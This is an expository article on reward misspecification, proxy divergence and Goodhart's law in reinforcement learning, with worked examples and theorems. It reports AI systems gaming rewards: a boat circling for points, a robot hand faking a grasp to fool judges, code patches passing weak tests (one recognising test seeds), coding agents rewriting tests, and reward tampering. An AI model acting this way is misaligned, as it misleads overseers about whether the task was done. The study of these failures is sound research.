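# Reward misspecification and proxy divergence in reinforcement learning agents

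## What a reward signal is and how it can miss the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward stands in for what the designers want, but seldom matches it perfectly. Reward misspecification means that the reward ranks some behaviours differently from how the designers would. When an agent optimises such a reward hard, the reward it collects can keep rising while performance on the designers' actual goal stalls or falls, a widening gap called proxy divergence.

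### The agent's loop and the value of a policy

The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent gets an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. In the simplest formal version, a Markov decision process, the agent observes the full state of the environment, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the action. (The Bayesian agents of later sections have to work from the whole history of actions and observations instead.)

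A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history. Researchers compare policies by their value, which is the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives by following the policy. The sum is usually discounted, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

For example, an apple-picking robot can be in either the shed or the orchard. It starts in the shed, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place. Each step it stays in the orchard, it picks an apple and earns a reward of 1. Every other step earns 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy that moves to the orchard and stays there earns discounted rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which sum to 9.

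There is a second way to get that 9. For each pair of state and action, add up how often the policy uses the pair, with the same discounting. The resulting list is the policy's occupancy measure. Our picker uses "move" in the shed once, at full weight, and "stay" in the orchard with a total weight of 9. The weights of any policy here sum to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ); some authors rescale them to sum to 1. Multiplying each weight by the reward for that pair and adding up gives the value, or in the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*:

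J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

The value J(π) of a policy π is the sum of its discounted visit counts F^π, each weighted by the reward function R. The environment and the policy determine the counts, and the reward function determines how much each visit is worth. Much of the theory about safe and unsafe proxies relies on this linear form.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the function that would score behaviour as the designers would on full reflection. Usually nobody can write this function down, so the agent optimises a proxy reward instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ranking. Under this definition, doubling every reward does not cause misspecification, because the ranking stays the same.

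Suppose the designer worries that the robot will dawdle in the shed and adds a bonus each time the robot sets out for the orchard. The table compares three policies. The picker goes to the orchard and stays. The hesitant picker tosses a fair coin at each step in the shed to decide whether to leave, and once it reaches the orchard, it stays. The shuttle walks back and forth between the shed and the orchard forever and never picks an apple.

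| Policy | Shed, stay | Shed, move | Orchard, stay | Orchard, move | True value | Proxy value, bonus 2 | Proxy value, bonus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Hesitant picker | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 8.18 | 10 | 10.91 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 10.53 | 15.79 |

With a bonus of 3, the best policy under the proxy is the shuttle, which is worthless. With a bonus of 2, the proxy is already misspecified because it ranks the shuttle above the hesitant picker, but it still ranks the picker highest. A perfect optimiser would then do exactly what the designer wants, but a learner that improves step by step could leave the hesitant policy for the shuttle and get stuck there. The harm from misspecification therefore depends on which policies the agent can reach and how hard it searches.

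Researchers dispute whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this excludes goals whose outcomes cannot be compared or put on a common scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. One condition is that, for any two outcomes, the preferences either rank one above the other or are indifferent between them.

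### Where the mismatch comes from

The standard example of a hand-written reward that misses its goal is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers put the game into a benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect racing. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

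The learning algorithm worked here, but the score left out finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based". In the apple robot example, potential-based shaping would give each place a score, say 0 for the shed and 3.33 for the orchard. Each step would then add to the robot's reward the discounted score of where it ends up minus the score of where it was. Setting out for the orchard still adds 3, but each step in the orchard subtracts 0.33 and each return to the shed subtracts 3.33. Over time these changes cancel, so the picker is back at 9 and the shuttle at 0. This repair only preserves a ranking that the underlying reward already gets right, and CoastRunners had no reward for finishing.

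**Rewards learned from people.** Designers can also leave the reward unwritten and fit one to human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They then trained a neural network to assign rewards such that the clip with the higher total would tend to be the preferred one:

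P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. A lead of 1 predicts a 73% preference, a lead of 3 about 95%. The agent trained on the network's output while new comparisons kept coming in. On simulated robots 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward; on Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, the results were more mixed.

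In one test in this work, all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. Human error cannot explain this, because the comparisons in these tests were generated from the game's true score. They covered only the agent's early, unskilled play. As the agent improved, it reached situations on which the network had no data, and there the learned reward captured only part of the true one.

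A reward based on human judgement can also miss the goal when the judges are mistaken. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators, who were watching a flat image, approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Many language model developers now use rewards learned from comparisons, and some replace the human judge with another model. Wang and colleagues note that the reward then has that model's blind spots.

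A program can judge answers in code and mathematics, but this doesn't fully prevent the reward from missing the goal. In SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues for training coding agents, the agent reads an issue and writes a patch. It receives a reward of 1 if the patch passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if not. Curators of such collections check that the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, but the tests may still accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one.

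Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the collection and found many tests that accept wrong patches and many that reject correct ones. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models labelled it incorrect and running a script exposed behaviour that the patch had broken. Even on tasks that had passed the rest of the audit, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong by this rule, and the auditors could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. One patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every test while ignoring an option that callers can set. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had at least one test that rejects correct fixes, often because it requires behaviour that the issue does not specify.

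Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gets a lower figure on different training data: 6.9% of 873 test-passing attempts were wrong fixes, or 10.5% counting every attempt that either of two reviewers called wrong. All the reviewers were language models, and no human checked their judgments. The two audits are hard to compare because they sampled different kinds of patches. Rajan examined repair attempts on artificially injected bugs, and those attempts had been chosen to train another model. The SWE-Gym audit sampled patches from a small model before it was trained. Neither number is a general error rate for test suites. Some of Rajan's cases are blatant, such as a patch that recognised the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

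Random errors in the reward tend to average out over training, but a weak test passes the same wrong program every time, so the agent is consistently rewarded for it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect on small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) learning short Python exercises, with either about three tests per exercise or about a hundred different ones. In the main model, 47.6% of the solutions that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones contained real bugs; most of the rest failed because of quirks in the stricter tests. Yet on new exercises, the model trained with weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points below the one trained with stricter tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps, so at this scale, training on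 a clearly misspecified reward did not make the model exploit the flaw more.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards, and reward tampering

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It still steered skilfully round obstacles, but it collected repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which an agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of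 the level instead, because the two nearly always went together during training.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The practical difference from misspecification is the remedy. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, it kept gathering shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this without any change to the reward. More varied training would not have helped the boat in CoastRunners, because going in circles scored higher. An agent can have both faults at once.

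In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers its reward instead of doing the task, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. Researchers have not settled on how to classify it. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

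### KL divergence

Several later results concern how far an agent's policy may move from a known base policy, and they measure the move by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

This quantity measures how strongly, on average, a sample drawn from P is evidence against the hypothesis that it came from Q. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

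Let F be a fair coin and B a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(F‖B) is 0.74 bits per toss, while KL(B‖F) is 0.53. The first is larger because half of the fair coin's tosses are tails, and each tail is strong evidence against B. Now replace B with a two-headed coin H. KL(H‖F) is exactly 1 bit per toss, since each head is twice as likely under H as under F. KL(F‖H) is infinite, because a single tail rules out H.

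The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters a great deal for an agent. The usual training objective for language models, as Wang and colleagues give it, subtracts a penalty proportional to KL(trained policy‖base policy). If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes half the time, the divergence is 1 bit per choice. If the base policy takes that action once in a thousand choices, the divergence is about 10 bits, and if it never takes it, the divergence is infinite. With the order reversed, the agent could spend half its choices on something the base policy would never do, follow the base policy in the rest, and have a divergence of 1 bit per choice.

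## When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

A proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe, as long as no change of policy that raises the proxy value lowers the true value. Skalse and colleagues made this requirement precise. Take an environment, two reward functions R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies that the agent might end up with. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

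J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable if it contains no such pair. The definition leaves out the training algorithm on purpose. Learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and sometimes they jump suddenly to very different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask only whether some improvement on the proxy could be a loss on the true reward.

In an example adapted from their paper, a household robot can clean any combination of three rooms. A clean kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, and a clean bedroom and a clean attic are worth 2 each. The proxy counts only the kitchen. The last column of the table shows an alternative proxy that gives one point for each clean room.

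| Rooms cleaned | True value | Kitchen-only proxy | One point per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom or attic | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bedroom and attic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Kitchen and one other | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The kitchen-only proxy gives a reward of 3 for cleaning just the kitchen and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the attic, while the true reward gives 3 and 4. This is the only one of the 28 pairs of combinations whose order is reversed, but a single reversal is enough to make the rewards hackable.

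The one-point-per-room proxy gives the kitchen and the bedroom the same score, although the kitchen is worth more, so it does not preserve the true ranking and is misspecified by Wang and colleagues' criterion. But it has no reversals, meaning it never scores a worse combination of rooms higher than a better one, so the robot cannot lose true value by gaining points.

It is hard to tell by eye which omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues' intuition that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any detail that stays in is not quite enough. Suppose the attic is worth only 1.5, less than either of the other rooms, and the proxy counts the kitchen at 3 and the bedroom at 2. The proxy still ranks the kitchen alone above the bedroom and attic together, by 3 to 2, while the true reward ranks it below them, by 3 to 3.5. In this example the omitted rooms must together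 be worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy values, which is 1.

### Why randomised policies remove the safe cases

The one-point-per-room proxy is safe only if the robot is limited to fixed combinations of rooms. If it can also randomise, it could always clean the bedroom and clean the attic 40% of the time. This policy earns an average of 1.4 proxy points, compared with 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but its true value is 2.8, compared with 3 for the kitchen.

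Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem uses three terms. A reward is trivial on a policy set if every policy in the set has the same value under it. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. An open set of policies contains, along with each policy, every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, all of whose states are reachable:

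*If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.*

The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so two rewards are unhackable on it only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

The proof is short for agents that may hold a lottery at the start and then follow whichever policy it picks. In the cleaning example, cleaning everything is best under both rewards and cleaning nothing is worst. Any other policy has the same value as some lottery between these two. Under the true reward, cleaning only the kitchen matches a lottery with a 3/7 chance of cleaning everything. Under the kitchen-only proxy, it matches cleaning everything for certain. A lottery with a 5/7 chance of cleaning everything lies between these. Its true value is 5, above the kitchen's 3, but its proxy value is about 2.1, below the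 kitchen's 3. Such a reversal is impossible only if every policy has the same matching lottery under both rewards, in which case the two rankings are identical.

This argument fails for agents that make a new choice in each state. In a corridor, tossing a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" is very different from tossing it at every step. For these agents, the proof instead relies on value being linear in the visit counts.

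The cleaning robot's policy can be described by the probabilities k, b and a with which it cleans the kitchen, bedroom and attic. Each policy is then a point in a cube, with true value 3k + 2b + 2a and proxy value 3k. Policies of equal true value lie on a plane, and policies of equal proxy value lie on another. If we move from the middle of the cube by lowering k by 0.1 and raising b and a by 0.1 each, the true value rises by 0.1 and the proxy value falls by 0.3.

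If the two planes through a point differ, they divide its surroundings into four wedges, and in two of these one value rises while the other falls. This is avoided only if the planes coincide and both values rise towards the same side, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one reward has the same value everywhere, which makes it trivial. In tasks with many steps, visit counts take the place of the three probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to a policy that tries every action can move its visit counts in every direction the environment allows. Because value is linear in these counts, two rewards that agree in one small region agree everywhere.

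Restricting the agent to good policies does not help, because the set of policies whose value is within any positive margin of the best still contains an open set. The set of policies that almost always take one particular action in each state, as a trained agent with a little random exploration would, also contains an open set.

Later accounts of the theorem often omit one of its two exceptions. Skalse and colleagues themselves mention only constant rewards in their abstract. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an unhackable proxy as a multiple of the true reward, which leaves out the trivial case and defines equivalence too narrowly. In the apple-picking example, the reward with potential-based shaping is not a multiple of the true reward, but it ranks every policy the same way. The shaping terms alone are a trivial reward, since they vary from step to step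 but sum to zero for every policy.

Neither exception is much use to a designer. A trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from, and an equivalent proxy must match the true reward in every comparison, including those between lotteries.

### Finite policy sets and simplification

If the agent can only end up with one of finitely many policies, safe and informative proxies do exist. The deterministic policies of a finite environment are such a set. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem needs a small correction, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. In its corrected form:

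*For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, and any reward R₁, there is a non-trivial reward R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent.*

The original version required only two policies with different visit counts. But with exactly two policies, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them as the true reward does or reverse them, so it cannot be safe without being equivalent to the true reward.

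We can prove the theorem by gradually changing R₁ into its negative without passing through a trivial reward. By the end, every strict ranking has reversed. Values change continuously, so the first pair to reverse must pass through a tie, and the reward at that moment is the R₂ of the theorem.

Such ties occur in the cleaning robot example when the kitchen's weight changes. If the bedroom and attic each have a weight of 2, the eight combinations of rooms keep their true order as long as the kitchen's weight is strictly between 2 and 4. At 2, the kitchen ties with the bedroom, which gives the same ranking as one point per room. At 4, it ties with the bedroom and attic together. Below 2 or above 4, some combinations rank in the wrong order.

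The proxies at 2 and 4 are simplifications of the true reward. A simplification turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, keeps every existing tie and reverses no rankings. Unhackability is looser, since it also lets the proxy break ties. A proxy with weights of 3, 2 and 2.1 is unhackable, but it is not a simplification because it separates the attic from the bedroom, which the owner values equally.

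Some rewards have no non-trivial simplification because they already have too many ties to preserve. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the policies in the set differ, and let E be the number in which policies of equal true value differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when D − E is at least 2. Preserving the existing ties uses up E directions. If only one is left, the designer can only scale the reward, which creates new ties only when the scale reaches zero and the reward becomes trivial.

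Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, where D is 2. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies. Each of the 12 has a simplification that ties two of the policies, but tying three always forces the fourth to tie. Their general formula calculates D from the visit-count vectors instead of the differences between them, which makes D one too large. As a result, one of their corollaries wrongly states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any set of two policies with different values. Tying the only two policies makes the reward trivial.

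These results guarantee that a safe proxy exists, but a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot check whether a given proxy is safe.

### Judging a proxy against a base policy

The theorem for stochastic policies implies that nearly every proxy in use is hackable, including those that have produced good agents. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition counts reversals in both directions. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would have a low proxy value and a high true value. This possibility makes the rewards hackable, but an agent trained on the proxy is very unlikely to find such a policy.

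Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with a wrong model of how the environment responds. The strict result also holds here, so on any policy set that contains an open set, the wrong model and the true one rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the two models are equivalent or one is trivial.

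With a tolerance, there is a safe range. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. Then no two policies can differ by more than ε in one direction under the model and by more than ε in the other direction in reality, provided that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With an error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 11 steps. If the agent looks 100 steps ahead with the same model, reversals of almost 50 are possible, out of a maximum value of 100. The bound is tight because a two-state environment reaches it. A model that is nearly right at each step can therefore be badly wrong about which long plan is better.

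Laidlaw and colleagues depart further from the strict definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind, which the paper represents as a base policy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens for at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy.

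This definition avoids two problems with the stricter one. The negative of the true reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but it is not a plausible proxy, and the correlation requirement excludes it. A mediocre result also does not count as hacking if it still improves on the base policy.

The verdict now depends on the base policy. The kitchen-only proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense whatever the robot did before. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it can come out three ways:

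| Base policy | Correlation r | True value of base policy | Verdict on the kitchen-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans each room 40% of the time | 0.73 | 2.8 | Not hackable |
| Cleans each room 50% of the time | 0.73 | 3.5 | Hackable |
| Cleans either the kitchen or the other two rooms, at even odds | −1 | 3.5 | Not a correlated proxy |

Every policy that always cleans the kitchen is optimal under the proxy. The worst of these cleans nothing else and has a true value of 3, which is higher than that of a base policy worth 2.8 but lower than that of one worth 3.5. The correlation is the same in both cases, so correlation alone does not show whether optimisation will do harm. In the last row, the robot has time for only one of two jobs, and the proxy rewards the less valuable one.

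The more lenient definition also gives a weaker assurance. A robot whose true value rises from 2.8 to 3 has not hacked its reward, even though it could have reached 7. Under the stricter definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a proxy is misspecified if its optimal policy has a lower true value than the best policy. A robot that cleans only the kitchen fails this test. Comparison with the base policy is probably more useful to a designer deciding whether to replace an existing system, but the designer can learn little from it about how much more true value was achievable.

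### Why a small average error can hide a large loss

Designers usually check a learned reward by measuring its average error on states and actions like those in the training data. This error can be tiny even when optimising the reward produces a very bad policy. The loss that matters is regret, the true value of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent ends up with.

Suppose a robot cleans one room per step. Its base policy picks the kitchen, bedroom and attic equally often, and their true rewards are 3, 2 and 2. Once in 10,000 steps it enters the cellar, where there is nothing to clean and the true reward is 0. A learned reward equals the true reward in the three rooms but gives the cellar 10.

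On the base policy's behaviour, the average error is 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.001 per step, while the average reward is 2.33. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward is about 0.98, so it is an excellent proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 steps would include no visit to the cellar, and a test on those samples would find no error. But the policy that maximises the learned reward goes to the cellar at every step, where the learned reward is 10 and the true reward is 0. The base policy gets a true reward of 2.33 per step and the best policy gets 3, so the regret is 3 per step, the whole of the best policy's reward.

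The error in a policy's estimated value is

Σ F^π(s, a) · (R̃(s, a) − R(s, a))

where R̃ is the learned reward and R the true one. The test on the data weights each mistake by how often the base policy makes that visit. After optimisation, the new policy's visits supply the weights. The robot goes to the cellar 10,000 times as often as before, so an average error of 0.001 becomes an error of 10. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimise it.

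Better correlation does not remove the problem. If the base policy never enters the cellar, the correlation is 1 and the measured error is 0, whatever value the learned reward assigns to the cellar. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) likewise note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a known correlation does not limit how low the true reward can be for states and actions that the base policy never visits.

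The loss is large only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to reach the overrated state much more often than the base policy did. If no policy could enter the cellar more than once in 5,000 steps, the error would add at most 0.002 per step to any estimate. Second, the error must be an overestimate. If the learned reward had given the cellar −10, the robot would have stayed away and lost nothing. Underrating a state does harm only if the state is worth visiting, as the kitchen is.

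A limit on the largest error, unlike a limit on the average error, also limits regret. If the learned reward is within c of the true reward for every state and action, the policy that is best under the learned reward has a regret of at most 2c per step. This is because the learned reward can overestimate that policy by at most c per step and underestimate the truly best policy by at most c per step. In the cellar example, c is 10, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy's error is also arbitrarily large in some states.

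A proxy reward that does a lot of damage can need only a small correction. Correcting the single entry for the cellar, for example, would make the learned reward perfect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that fixing the reward on a few transitions may be enough to restore the best policy, and they look for those transitions among the ones the optimised agent visits. Their method repeatedly trains an agent on the current reward, collects judgements comparing its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the original proxy. The training favours lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy ranked too high, and leaves the proxy unchanged where it agrees with the judgements.

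On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this approach needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the researchers simulated the judgements with a mathematical model of preference, so the results do not cover judges who are consistently fooled, like the people who approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

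## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

The robot that heads for the cellar illustrates Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law:

- Regressional: the proxy is the true reward plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. If a learned reward misjudges every episode slightly at random, the episode with the top score is probably one that it overrated.
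- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary behaviour fails for extreme behaviour. The learned reward that overrated the cellar failed in this way.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so that training on it produces longer answers that are no better.
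- Adversarial: an agent manipulates the proxy itself. Wang and colleagues list the rewriting of tests by coding agents as a typical pattern.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional mechanism as apparently the easiest to handle, because a designer can estimate the likely error and allow for it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were not capable enough to produce them, and warned that their results might not apply to models capable of producing them.

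### Choosing by a noisy score

To illustrate the regressional mechanism, suppose an agent can choose among many behaviours whose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Each behaviour's proxy score is its true reward plus an independent error from the same distribution. A behaviour with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true reward of 2, because the true reward and the error each contribute half of the score on average.

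At a score of 6, the expected true reward is 3. The gap between proxy and true reward has grown from 2 to 3, but the true reward has still gone up. Searching through more behaviours has the same effect. The top scorer among 100 behaviours averages a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true reward of about 1.8. Among 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7, whereas an agent that could see the true rewards would get 3.9 from the same set. The error makes the search less productive, but searching harder never lowers the expected true reward.

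In general, if the true reward has variance a and the error has variance b, the expected true reward is a/(a + b) times the score. This is the correction that *Embedded Agency* refers to. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and one behaviour scores 4 with an error variance of 1, while another scores 5 in a part of the task where the error variance is 4. Their expected true rewards are 2 and 1, so the designer should prefer the behaviour with the lower score. If every behaviour has the same error variance, the correction lowers all the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged.

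Even in this mild case, the proxy is less informative among the behaviours that score highest on it. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.71 over all behaviours, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation falls to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. A weak correlation among the top candidates therefore does not show that optimisation has started to do harm.

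### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The table gives the expected true reward at each proxy score for three kinds of independent error, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is standard normal, so its overall correlation with the proxy is 0.71 in every column. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. The chance that it exceeds a large x falls roughly as 1/x³.

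| Proxy score | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true reward peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average across all behaviours, because very high scores come mostly from large errors. A behaviour can score 10 with a true reward of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two moderately rare events are far more probable together than one extremely rare one. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is about 18,000 times as likely as the first, so a score of 10 gives little information about the true reward.

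Exponentially distributed error is the boundary case. The probability of an error falls by the same factor with each extra point of size. Raising the required score therefore makes high scorers at every level of true reward rarer by the same factor, so the mix of true rewards among them stays the same.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of the first and last columns. They model optimisation as picking at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and its tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected true reward grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward returns to its average. Their theorem requires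 a slightly stronger form of heavy-tailedness, which the common examples satisfy. They also prove a related result for agents trained with a KL penalty.

### When further optimisation helps, stalls or does harm

The outcome depends on the tails of both distributions, and on whether the error depends on the true reward:

| Tails and dependence | Effect of stronger selection | Expected true reward in the limit |
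|---|---|---|
| Independent error, tail thinner than any exponential | Helps | Approaches its maximum, or grows without limit |
| Independent power-law error, true reward with a thicker power-law tail | Helps | Grows without limit |
| Independent exponential error, true reward with a thinner tail | Useless beyond a point | A plateau above the average |
| Independent heavy-tailed error, true reward with a sufficiently thinner tail | Harmful beyond a point | The average |
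| Heavy-tailed error, with the thickest tail for the worst options | Harmful beyond a point | The minimum, or minus infinity if there is none |

Researchers name these regimes in two incompatible ways. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero, so that more optimisation is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that more optimisation is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also consider the expected true reward. They call the law benign if the expected true reward goes to its maximum while the correlation vanishes, as with normal errors. They call it weak if the expected true reward stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong only if it goes to the minimum. With an independent power-law error, the law can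 therefore be strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

Proxy score and true reward can be negatively correlated among top scorers, even when the error is independent of the true reward, because the higher the value a heavy-tailed error must exceed, the further it overshoots on average. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/x⁴. Then an error that must exceed some large value will on average be one and a half times that value. To pass a threshold of 10, a behaviour with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10 and gets 15 on average, for a proxy score of 15. A behaviour with a true reward of 1 needs an error of only 9 and gets 13.5 on average, for a score of 14.5, so the worse behaviour scores higher on average among those that pass.

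El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from their results. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates may be counterproductive. The limit is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Under this rule, selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of at least 0.99995.

This rule is too strict for many cases because it comes from a case where the errors have thick tails and the true reward has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors and the same correlation of 0.99, the paper's approximation implies that the correlation fades only when selection goes beyond about one candidate in 50 billion. In another of its examples, the true reward and the error both follow power laws, and the error has the thicker tail but is small overall. Harm then begins only when selection reaches about one candidate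 in 4 million.

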